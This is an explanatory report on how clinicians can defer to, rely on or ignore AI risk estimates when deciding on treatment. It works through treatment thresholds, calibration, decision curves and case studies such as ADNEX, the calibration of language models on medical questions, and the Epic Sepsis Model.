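# Deferring to or relying on AI risk estimates in medical treatment: payoff guarantees when the reported probabilities are wrong

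## The treatment decision and three ways to use an AI risk estimate

Clinical prediction models are algorithms that estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Older models use regression on a few measurements, while newer ones use machine learning, in some cases with a whole electrocardiogram as input. Doctors consult them when deciding on surgery, drugs, referral and follow-up. The stated probability can differ from the rate at which such patients turn out to have the disease, so a clinician who acts on it may treat people who would do better untreated, or fail to treat people who need it. Decision theory, the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain, addresses how much weight to give the estimate. Medicine has had a formal answer for the simplest case since the 1970s, but that answer assumes the probability is right.

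The reported risk, r, is the probability the AI gives that a patient has the condition. The true rate, q, is the share of patients with that reported risk who have the condition. Most of the difficulty comes from the gap between r and q. The true rate describes a group rather than a person, and it depends on how the model sorts people. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that one forecaster can put the chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% without either being wrong, because each forecast averages over a different set of days.

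### The treatment threshold

Take a clinician who must either treat a patient or not, with no further test on offer. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the condition: how much better that person fares treated than untreated. Let H be the harm of treating someone who does not have it: how much worse that person fares treated than untreated. If a fraction q of such patients have the condition, treating them changes the average outcome by

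qB − (1 − q)H

which is positive when q exceeds

t = H/(B + H).

This t is the treatment threshold. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the rule in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm.

As a running example, suppose treatment reduces any patient's health by 1 unit through side effects. A patient with the condition loses 10 units if untreated, but only the 1 unit from side effects if treated. Then B = 9, H = 1 and t = 0.10. Counting "do not treat" as 0, the average net benefit of treating is 9q − (1 − q) = 10q − 1 units per patient. If the AI reports a risk of 15% and the true rate is also 15%, treating gains 0.5 units per patient. If only 6% of the patients with that report have the condition, treating loses 0.4 units per patient,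 and the clinician should not treat them.

These numbers match a real case. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that 10% is an often recommended threshold, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. But clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which imply benefit-to-harm ratios from 19 down to 1.5. For a different condition, an American guideline on drugs to prevent breast cancer sets a much lower cutoff, a five-year risk of 1.66%, which Dominitz and Manski (2026) use as an example in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare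 Varies with an Uncertain Event*. Treating that cutoff as a threshold in Pauker and Kassirer's sense implies valuing the benefit at about 59 times the harm.

The rule leaves out the option of testing first, which Pauker and Kassirer added in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Adding it gives two thresholds, with testing as the best choice between them. The rule also needs care when the "condition" is a future event that the treatment is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss recurrent blood clots, where the clot both defines the disease and is the bad outcome, so a careless analyst counts it twice. They treat the predisposition as certain and ask how high the risk of a clot must be to justify treatment. The threshold then becomes the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction. If a drug prevents 80% of clots and does harm equivalent to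 a 2% risk of a clot, it is worth taking when the risk of a clot is above 2.5%. The payoff from treating is still a linear function of the risk and is zero at the threshold, so the reasoning that follows still applies with a different t.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its reported risks match the true rates, so that 15% of patients given a 15% risk have the condition. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the model ranks patients. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher reported risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

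Two invented models show how far the properties can come apart. Both assess the same 1,000 patients, of whom 120 have the condition. Model A is calibrated and barely discriminates, with an AUROC of 0.52:

| Reported risk | Patients | With the condition | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 500 | 55 | 11% |
| 13% | 500 | 65 | 13% |

Model B separates the patients much better, with an AUROC of 0.69, but its reported risks are far too low:

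| Reported risk | Patients | With the condition | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 8% | 500 | 100 | 20% |

With the threshold at 10%, a clinician who accepts Model A's estimates as correct treats everyone and gains 200 units in total. One who accepts Model B's estimates as correct treats no one and gains nothing, although half of the patients have a true rate of 20% and treating them would have gained 500 units. Model B provides more useful information, but the clinician can use it only by knowing that a reported "8%" means a true rate of 20%.

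AUROC cannot detect the fault in Model B because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which had an AUROC of 0.91 in a validation study of 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but it would direct even women at extremely high risk away from advanced surgery.

A milder problem has occurred with models in actual use. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. NICE Framingham looks marginally better on discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham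 would select 206.

Researchers nonetheless check calibration much less often than discrimination. Of the studies in the systematic review *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, 64% reported discrimination metrics and none assessed calibration. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* describes AUROC as the dominant metric in research on childhood appendicitis. A clinician who reads such a study learns how well the model ranks patients, but very little about whether to treat a patient with a reported risk of 15%.

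### Why calibrated reports justify deferring

Deferring means acting on the reported risk r as if it were the true rate, which means treating if r is at least t and not treating otherwise. Researchers also call this plug-in prediction, best response, or trusting the prediction. When the reports are calibrated, no other rule based only on the report does better on average.

A rule based only on the report cannot distinguish between patients with the same report, so it can vary only the fraction f of that group it treats. The payoff per patient in the group is f × [qB − (1 − q)H]. Calibration means that q = r, so the bracket is positive when r is above t and negative when r is below it. The best choice is therefore f = 1 above the threshold and f = 0 below it, which is what deferring does. Since this is true for every group, deferring is also best for all the groups together.

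Gopalan and Hu prove this for any set of actions and any payoffs. They also prove a converse, that if deferring is the best rule for every possible decision, the reports must be calibrated. The converse needs every possible decision because a badly calibrated model can still lead to the best choices in a particular one. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the case of a forecaster who says 40% when the true rate is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. Someone who acts only when the forecast is above 50% makes the same choices as with perfect forecasts. Likewise, in the running example, a report of 15% leads to the same choice as the true rate of 12%, because both are above 10%. The patient has still heard the wrong number, which may matter for other reasons.

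*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) separates the guarantee into two parts, "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No regrets" is the result just proved. "No surprises" means that the average payoff matches what the reports imply, so a hospital that treats a thousand patients at a calibrated 15% can plan on gaining about 500 units. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the related argument that, if predictions are calibrated across cases of equal utility, the policy with the highest expected utility also yields the highest total utility over the whole run of cases. This gives an institution with many patients a good reason to care about expected payoffs.

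The theorem compares deferring only with other rules that use the report and nothing else, and its guarantee holds only on average over patients. As Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, observes, a predictor that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but does not help tell patients apart. A calibrated report can also be wrong for a recognisable minority. Suppose that 1,000 patients receive a report of 15% and 150 of them have the condition, as calibration requires, but that among 100 of them who share some feature of their medical history, only 6 have it. Treating these 100 loses an average of 0.4 units per patient. A clinician who knows what the feature means can do better than defer. This is consistent with the theorem, because the clinician is using more than the report.

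### Ignoring, deferring and relying within limits

Usually the model's calibration is uncertain and the clinician has information that the model lacks. A clinician or hospital then has three ways to use the report.

One option is to ignore the estimate and take the default action, meaning whatever one would do without the AI, such as treating everyone in a group or no one. The default can be hard to beat. In the ADNEX validation study, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. With B = 9 and H = 1, advanced surgery for all of them gives an average payoff of about 3.9 per patient. A perfect model would raise this to about 4.4, a gain of only about 0.5, by sparing women with benign tumours the surgery. An unreliable model could reduce the payoff by more than 0.5.

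Another way is to defer to the estimate. Guidelines that combine a risk calculator with a fixed cut-off come close to this. The breast cancer guideline is one example, although it recommends that doctors consider the drug, not that they prescribe it.

The remaining way is to rely on the report within limits, using it as evidence while allowing for its possible error and for what the clinician knows about the patient. Suppose the hospital is confident that the true rate lies within an error bound e of the reported risk. If e is 3 percentage points and the reported risk is 15%, the true rate is between 12% and 18%, and treating is right anywhere in that range. If e is 10 points, the range is 5% to 25%, which includes rates on both sides of the threshold, so the clinician can't decide from the report alone.

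Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, describe the same spectrum in general terms. At one extreme, the decision maker acts as if the forecast were fully correct, and at the other, as if it carried no information. In between, the forecast and its guarantee limit the set of possible true rates, and the decision maker picks the rule with the best worst-case payoff over that set. A stronger guarantee makes the set smaller, and full calibration reduces it to the forecast itself. Their uninformed extreme is more pessimistic than most hospital defaults because it guards against every conceivable outcome, whereas a hospital that ignores the AI still knows roughly how common the disease is among its patients.

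Readers who know machine learning may misread "defer", because "learning to defer" there means that the AI passes a case to a human. In this report, a clinician defers to the AI's risk estimate. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the learning-to-defer problem to Madras and colleagues and describes it as building human experts' decisions into the cost function that the system minimises. The simplest version uses a confidence cut-off. For example, the baseline in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is a classifier that keeps a case when its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise sends it to one of several people.

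### Worst-case payoff and regret

Comparing these ways of using a report requires a measure of how badly each can turn out. A rule's worst-case payoff is its lowest expected payoff across all situations consistent with what is known. Its regret is the payoff lost compared with the action that would be best if the true rate were known, and its maximum regret is the largest regret across those same situations.

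Take the report of 15% again, with the true rate known only to lie between 5% and 25%:

| Action | Payoff if q = 5% | Payoff if q = 25% | Worst-case payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the true rate is 5%, treating yields 0.5 less than doing nothing, and this is the maximum regret from treating. If the true rate is 25%, a clinician who does not treat forgoes 1.5. A clinician minimising maximum regret would therefore treat, while one maximising the worst-case payoff would not.

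Part of this disagreement comes from where the payoff scale puts zero. The table measures payoffs against not treating, so not treating always scores zero and looks safe. The original description of the example instead measures health lost. On that scale, treating always loses 1 unit and not treating loses between 0.5 and 2.5, so the worst case favours treating. Regret is the same on both scales because it compares two actions in the same situation, and the zero point cancels. Which criterion a hospital should adopt is a matter for the choice of threshold, but a worst-case payoff means little unless the reader knows what it is measured against.

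Authors also differ on what counts as the best action. Dominitz and Manski compare a rule with the ideal choice for someone who knows the true probability for each type of patient. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, compare a threshold on the reported risk with the best other threshold on the same reports, chosen in hindsight. The second standard is easier to meet because it doesn't require information missing from the reports.

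Average payoff determines how many patients do well, but clinicians still have reason to care about guarantees, mainly because they don't know that average. To compute the expected payoff of treating at a reported 15%, they would need the true rate, which is uncertain and varies from place to place. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues note that disease rates differ greatly between centres, and that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer. A regional hospital that adopts a model from a university hospital may not yet have a record of how accurate the reported risks are for its own patients.

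Averaging over many patients does not help either. Bad luck with individual patients tends to even out over a year, but miscalibration biases every case with the same report in the same direction. A hospital that treats 1,000 patients at a reported 15%, when the true rate is 6%, should expect to be about 400 units worse off than if it had treated none. A limit on maximum regret is attractive here because, as Dominitz and Manski put it, a rule with small maximum regret is close to optimal in every population under consideration, so the hospital does not need to know which one it serves.

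Such protection can mean giving up a benefit. In the example with a true rate between 5% and 25%, a hospital that never treats avoids any loss relative to the default, but if the reported 15% is correct, it gives up 0.5 units for every patient who receives that report.

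## How reported risks go wrong and what acting on them costs

When a hospital defers to an AI's risk estimates, some errors in those estimates change no decisions, while others leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never installed the system. The outcome depends largely on the direction of the error and on whether the treatment threshold is above or below the share of patients who have the condition.

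### Forms of miscalibration

Statisticians often summarise miscalibration in two numbers. They convert each reported risk r into log-odds, ln[r/(1 − r)], and use patients' actual outcomes to fit the equation

log-odds of the true rate = a + b × log-odds of the reported risk.

The reports are calibrated if the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, use this equation to distinguish four errors. With a slope of 1, a negative intercept means the reports are too high throughout, and a positive intercept means they are too low. A slope below 1 means the reports are too extreme: low reported risks are too low and high ones are too high. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average risk. The table shows what two reported risks would mean under invented values of a and b.

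| Form | a | b | True rate when the report is 5% | True rate when the report is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | −1 | 1 | 1.9% | 27% |
| Underestimation | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 73% |
| Too extreme | −0.69 | 0.5 | 10.3% | 33% |
| Too moderate | 1.39 | 2 | 1.1% | 80% |

In the last two rows, reported and true risk are equal at 20% and diverge on either side. With an intercept of −1, a reported risk of 15% corresponds to a true rate of 6%, which is the error in the running example.

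Real models combine these forms of error. *Prognostic models for mortality and hospitalisation risk* (2026) describes Australian models for chronic lung disease whose predictions were too moderate for every outcome, with calibration slopes above 1. They slightly overestimated the risk of hospitalisation and underestimated the risk of death. The mortality estimates were accurate for risks below 10% and too low above that, so the error would matter mainly to a clinician whose threshold for acting is above 10%.

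The two numbers can also look perfect while the model is wrong for a subgroup, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, the patients with a telling medical history in the previous section had a 6% rate even though they received a calibrated report of 15%. Van Calster and Vickers acknowledge that patients with different combinations of characteristics can receive the same reported risk, which may be accurate for only some of them. They left the effect of such errors on decisions to later research.

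### Where the errors come from

A change in the mix of patients is a common cause of wrong risk estimates. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give a hypothetical example from breast imaging. A model sorts lesions into "probably benign" and "low suspicion", and its developers trained it where the two categories occurred in a ratio of 90 to 10. For one image, it reports a 30% probability of "low suspicion". The starting odds of that category were 1 to 9 and the reported odds are 3 to 7, so the evidence in the image multiplied the odds by about 3.9. At a clinic where the ratio is 60 to 40, the starting odds are 4 to 6, and multiplying them by 3.9 gives a probability of 72%, but the unadjusted model still reports 30% for the same image. If 1% of "probably benign" lesions and 6% of "low suspicion" lesions are malignant, the risk of cancer at that clinic is 4.6%, while the unadjusted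 report implies 2.5%.

A change of this kind, in which only the frequencies of the categories differ, adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so it appears as an error in the intercept. The slope changes when the predictors are more or less informative in the new hospital than in the old one. Fitting a model to too few patients also distorts the slope, because the model learns chance patterns (overfitting) and its reported probabilities for new patients are too extreme.

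Some errors come from the training method. Deaths are rare in most hospital data, so developers sometimes train a model as if deaths and survivals were equally common. This can help the model tell the two apart, but it inflates the reported risks. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model trained this way to predict deaths in intensive care. On outside data, its Brier score was 0.174. This score is the average squared gap between the reported risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Giving every patient the average risk would have scored 0.105. Recalibrating the model on data from its original source cut its average calibration error there from 17–19 percentage points to about 1, but in the outside population the calibration slope was still only 0.72, compared with an ideal of 1.

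Using a model can also undo its calibration. Humpherys and Jones point out that their event rates hold only if the AI's output does not change patients' care. If a high reported risk leads to treatment that prevents the event, the true rate among such patients falls below the reported risk.

### Net benefit and the decision curve

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 as a way to judge a model by the decisions it leads to. Its measure is net benefit. A clinician treats everyone whose reported risk is at least t, and the analyst counts the true positives (TP, treated patients who have the condition) and the false positives (FP, treated patients who do not) among n patients:

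net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The weight t/(1 − t) equals H/B, the ratio of harm to benefit. At a threshold of 10% the weight is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. Multiplying net benefit by B, the benefit of one correct treatment, gives the average payoff per patient from the previous section.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for the model and one for each default action. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0. The net benefit of treating everyone is positive at low thresholds, falls to 0 where the threshold equals the share of patients with the condition (the event rate), and is negative above that. Readers who disagree about the threshold, as the clinicians in the ovarian tumour example did, can each look up their own. Van Calster and Vickers call a model clinically harmful at a given threshold if its net benefit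 is lower than that of the better default.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have a true risk of 3% and the other 200 have a true risk of 13%, so 50 have the condition. The threshold is 10%, with B = 9 and H = 1 as before.

| Reports | Reported risks | Patients treated | TP | FP | Net benefit per 1,000 | Payoff in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3% and 13% | 200 | 26 | 174 | 6.7 | +60 |
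| Four times too high | 12% and 52% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | −55.6 | −500 |
| Half as high | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of the patients is the same in all three rows, so the AUROC is 0.67 in each. The better default here is to treat no one, because only 5% have the condition. Reports that are four times too high are clinically harmful, because the hospital would be 500 units better off without them. Reports that are half as high as they should be leave the hospital where its default would, without the 60 units that accurate reports would have gained.

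Underestimation can have worse effects than this. Model B in the previous section was clinically harmful because deferring to it meant treating no one, although the patients' average risk was 12%, above the threshold, and treating all of them would have gained 200 units.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, reduces both comparisons to rates that a hospital can observe. If s is the share of patients the model flags for treatment and y is the rate of the condition among them, then

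net benefit = s × (y − t)/(1 − t).

Following the model is therefore better than treating no one exactly when the rate among flagged patients is above the threshold. By a similar argument, it is better than treating everyone exactly when the rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold. In the example, accurate reports flag a group with a rate of 13%. Inflated reports also flag 800 patients whose rate is 3%, which lowers the flagged group's rate to 5%, half the 10% threshold.

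These conditions are easier to meet than full calibration. A model can misstate most risks and still help, as long as it puts patients on the right side of the threshold. But rates from a small validation study are uncertain, and Hoessly recommends showing that uncertainty alongside the curve.

### Which errors do harm

Van Calster and Vickers simulated patients to find out when each form of miscalibration makes a model harmful. They generated 500,000 patients per scenario, with event rates of 1%, 20% or 70% and a single predictor whose strength gave AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. Because they had set up the population, they could calculate every patient's true risk. They then distorted these risks by changing the intercept or the slope, which leaves the patients' ranking unchanged, and compared the resulting decision curves with those for accurate reports and for the two defaults.

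Miscalibration generally lowered net benefit, but it caused clinical harm only at certain thresholds. Overestimating risk was harmful over a range of thresholds above the event rate, where using the model was worse than treating no one. Underestimating risk was harmful over a range below the event rate, where using the model was worse than treating everyone. Reported risks that were too extreme caused harm on both sides of the event rate, because they underestimate low risks and overestimate high ones. Miscalibration did less damage when the threshold was close to the event rate or when the model discriminated well. Good discrimination probably helps because it leaves few patients near the threshold, so a given distortion moves fewer of them across it.

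Reports that were too moderate never did harm, and Hoessly's conditions help to explain why. Suppose that reported and true risks agree at about the event rate. If the treatment threshold is above that rate, every patient the model flags has a true risk even higher than the reported one. The flagged group is therefore worth treating, and using the model is better than treating no one, although the clinician misses some patients who would have benefited. If the threshold is below the event rate, every unflagged patient has a true risk even lower than the reported one. Leaving them untreated is therefore right, and using the model is better than treating everyone, although the clinician still treats some patients who would not benefit. As the reports bunch more tightly around the average, the result approaches that of the better default, treating everyone or treating no one, but does not fall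 below it.

Van Calster and Vickers illustrate the pattern with testicular cancer. After chemotherapy for cancer that has spread, surgeons commonly remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation does no good if only benign tissue remains. The researchers built a model to predict benign tissue from the records of 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had only benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where 27% did. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was 0.53, so the reported probabilities were far too extreme.

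The model was harmful at thresholds up to 15% and from 65% to 90%. The upper range probably matters most to a cautious surgeon. The model predicts benign tissue, so acting on its prediction means leaving the nodes in place, and few surgeons would do that without being fairly sure. In that range, operating on everyone would have been better than following the model. Recalibration removed the harm, but it was tested on the same Indiana patients used to fit it, so it may work less well elsewhere.

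Published validations also match the simulations. NICE Framingham, the British cardiovascular model that overestimated risk, was harmful at thresholds from about 20%, its traditional threshold, upwards. In that population, 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed cardiovascular disease. In a study of men referred for prostate biopsy, 40.7% had cancer. One model underestimated their risk and was harmful at some thresholds below 40.7%, while another overestimated it and was harmful at some thresholds above 40.7%.

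### Reporting only the most likely diagnosis

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still lead to a badly wrong risk if the software around it discards most of its output. Some systems calculate a probability for each possible diagnosis and then pass only the leading one to the next step, such as a triage rule or an insurance form. Humpherys and Jones work through a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort:

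| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days for patients with that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease | 52% | 0.1% |
| Musculoskeletal pain | 18% | 0.1% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% |

Multiplying each diagnosis's probability by its risk and adding the results gives a 5.6% risk of death or cardiac arrest. If the system passes on only "gastroesophageal disease", the next step uses the 0.1% risk for that diagnosis, which is more than fifty times too low. Of 1,000 patients with this output, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest, 55 of them among the 300 with a serious cause.

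Humpherys and Jones separate two faults. The first is that reporting only the leading diagnosis loses information. Suppose two patients have the same leading diagnosis, which has a probability of 70% and carries a 1% risk. If the other 30% lies on a disease with a 2% risk, the patient's overall risk is 1.3%. If it lies on a disease with a 90% risk, the overall risk is 27.7%. Both patients get the same label, so no later step can recover the difference. The second fault is that 0.1% is the risk for patients who have gastroesophageal disease, but some of the patients the model labels that way have a missed aortic dissection. A hospital could fix this second fault by recording outcomes for patients with each label and using those rates instead.

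Humpherys and Jones prove that the label and the full set of probabilities lead to the same decision if the label's risk is far enough from the threshold. The distance must exceed the total probability of the other diagnoses multiplied by the largest difference in risk between any of them and the leading diagnosis. In the chest example, this is 0.48 × 0.499, or about 24 percentage points, so the same decision isn't guaranteed at a threshold of 2%.

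Their insurance example shows how this can affect a patient. An insurer pays for a scan if the 30-day risk is at least 2%. It approves the scan if it uses the full list of diagnoses, but refuses if it uses only the leading one. It also refuses if it receives only the two benign diagnoses and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. But suppose the form shows that unlisted diagnoses account for 30% of the probability and carry risks between 10% and 50%. The insurer can then calculate that the patient's risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, and approve the scan without knowing what those diagnoses are.

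The weighted average equals the patient's risk only if the model's probabilities are right and nothing else known about the patient changes the risk within each diagnosis. If something else does change it, the average can be further from the true risk than a well-chosen label. All the figures are invented, so they show how large the error could be, but not how often it occurs.

### Language models' stated probabilities

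Clinicians can now ask a general-purpose language model for a probability. The number may be the chance that the model's answer is correct, or the chance that the patient has or will have a condition. The threshold rule needs the chance of the condition, but researchers have mostly measured whether a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct. Their usual measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers.

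*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested models that are now old and found all of them overconfident, especially the smaller ones. The confidence the models wrote out was usually less accurate than the probabilities they computed internally for each possible answer. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them newer, on 2,000 examination-style questions from 20 medical specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average calibration error, at 6 percentage points, followed closely by GPT-5, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 13. Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 4 points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine,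 where the models were overconfident. A model's average error can therefore hide a subgroup error of the kind described above.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, October 2026) compared newer systems on 172 rheumatology examination questions and on a set of case descriptions, each with up to 18 candidate diagnoses. Several of the systems were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The figures below are for the English versions and, for the case descriptions, include only the 52 cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the candidates.

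| System | Exam: average probability | Exam: correct | Cases: average probability | Cases: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99% | 99% | 81% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91% | 98% | 70% | 63% |
| Clef | 91% | 93% | 62% | 60% |
| Jev | 92% | 92% | 66% | 50% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 93% | 86% | 73% | 40% |

GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, came close on both tasks, and its 4-point gap on the 52 cases could easily be chance. Jev's probabilities were almost exactly right on the examination but 16 points too high on the cases. Of the answers Jev gave a probability of at least 90%, 98.5% were correct on the examination but only 11 of 13 were correct on the cases. Even within rheumatology, good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

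Another 18 cases did not list the correct diagnosis. Six of the nine system configurations still gave at least one wrong answer a probability of 90% or more. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it.

The training method also affects a model's calibration. Tang and Chen (2026, *OmniMed-Jev*) trained two versions of a small medical image model on the same images. One learned to write its answer as text, and the other learned to output a probability for every candidate answer. Their accuracy was similar on most tasks. The text version's probabilities, which Tang and Chen reconstructed from the likelihood of each written answer, were off by 13 to 42 points across tasks, compared with 1 to 9 points for the probability version. The probability version also received more detailed training signals, so the output format may not explain the whole difference.

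Treatment decisions need accurate probabilities, but according to *CURA* (2026), most work on clinical language models for risk prediction pays little attention to calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual outcome rates. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5's estimates of the probability that each of 175 patients with a brain haemorrhage would leave hospital disabled or die. GPT-5 ranked the patients as well as a model trained on the hospital's own data, with an AUROC of 0.85 for both. But its probabilities were too low, and their Brier score was worse than that of assigning every patient the average risk.

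In that study, 79% of patients had a poor outcome, so a threshold of 50% is well below the event rate. Van Calster and Vickers found that underestimating risk does harm at such thresholds. At 50%, GPT-5's net benefit was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for treating everyone as high-risk. The difference is equivalent to losing 9 true positives per 100 patients, although the confidence intervals overlap. At a threshold of 80%, just above the event rate, GPT-5's net benefit was 0.16, compared with −0.03 for treating everyone as high-risk. The researchers ran GPT-5 in August 2025, and later models may do better.

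Language models adapted for risk prediction can instead overestimate risk. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports on a model for the one-year risk of diabetes whose raw output averaged 21%, when only 6% of patients developed the disease. In *Cite What You Explore* (2026), the raw risks that language models gave for eight diseases were less accurate, by Brier score, than assigning every patient the average risk. After recalibration, the same models had a higher net benefit at every threshold tested than reviewing every patient, so their raw outputs, like Model B's, contained useful information even though the probabilities were wrong.

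A language model's risk estimate can also depend on how the user phrases the request. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that outputs about deaths in intensive care varied substantially with the prompt, even when the clinical data stayed the same. If a hospital measures such a model's calibration with one prompt, the result may not hold for others.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

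Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, which produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Outside researchers then found poor discrimination and calibration at several health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AUROCs in those studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the order comes late.

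In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a different machine-learning method and which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model. To compare the sites, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

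| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same encounters, version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis.

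Tuttle and colleagues state that a higher score means a higher risk of sepsis but is not an absolute probability. A score of 14 therefore does not mean a 14% risk, and a clinician can't compare it directly with a treatment threshold. Cut-offs also don't carry over between hospitals. Emory's cut-off of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan, and Michigan's cut-off of 14 would set off many more false alarms at Emory. Wong and colleagues provide calibration plots for each site in a supplement, but their discussion is about discrimination and the number of alerts.

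They suggest several reasons for the differences. The model seems better at detecting infections patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital, which are harder to predict. It did worse at the two systems that consisted only of a specialist referral centre, where patients are more complex and stay longer. It also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before a usable score was available, so the researchers had to leave those cases out.

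Hoessly's condition can be applied by comparing the share of flagged encounters that were sepsis with a treatment threshold. Suppose that responding to an alert harms a patient without sepsis a quarter as much as it helps a patient with sepsis, which makes the threshold 20%. In Michigan, where 13% of flagged encounters were sepsis, responding to every alert would be worse than responding to none, by the equivalent of about 16 true positives per 1,000 encounters. In Oregon, where the share was 26%, it would be better by the equivalent of about 11. If the response is only a quick bedside check with a threshold of 5%, responding to every alert is worthwhile at all four sites.

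These figures count each hospital stay once, which makes the model look better. In practice, nurses and doctors must decide what to do about each alert when it appears. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis followed within 12 hours for only 3% to 5% of scores above the cut-off, so staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

Tuttle and colleagues studied this gap by using the untuned model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. In the usual analysis by stay, a patient who develops sepsis counts as detected if the score was high at any time in the eight hours before onset. A patient who never develops it contributes the highest score of the whole stay, which is often short. This analysis gave an AUROC of 0.86. When the researchers instead judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.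 Wong and colleagues' analysis of individual scores gave higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Local tuning may account for part of the difference.

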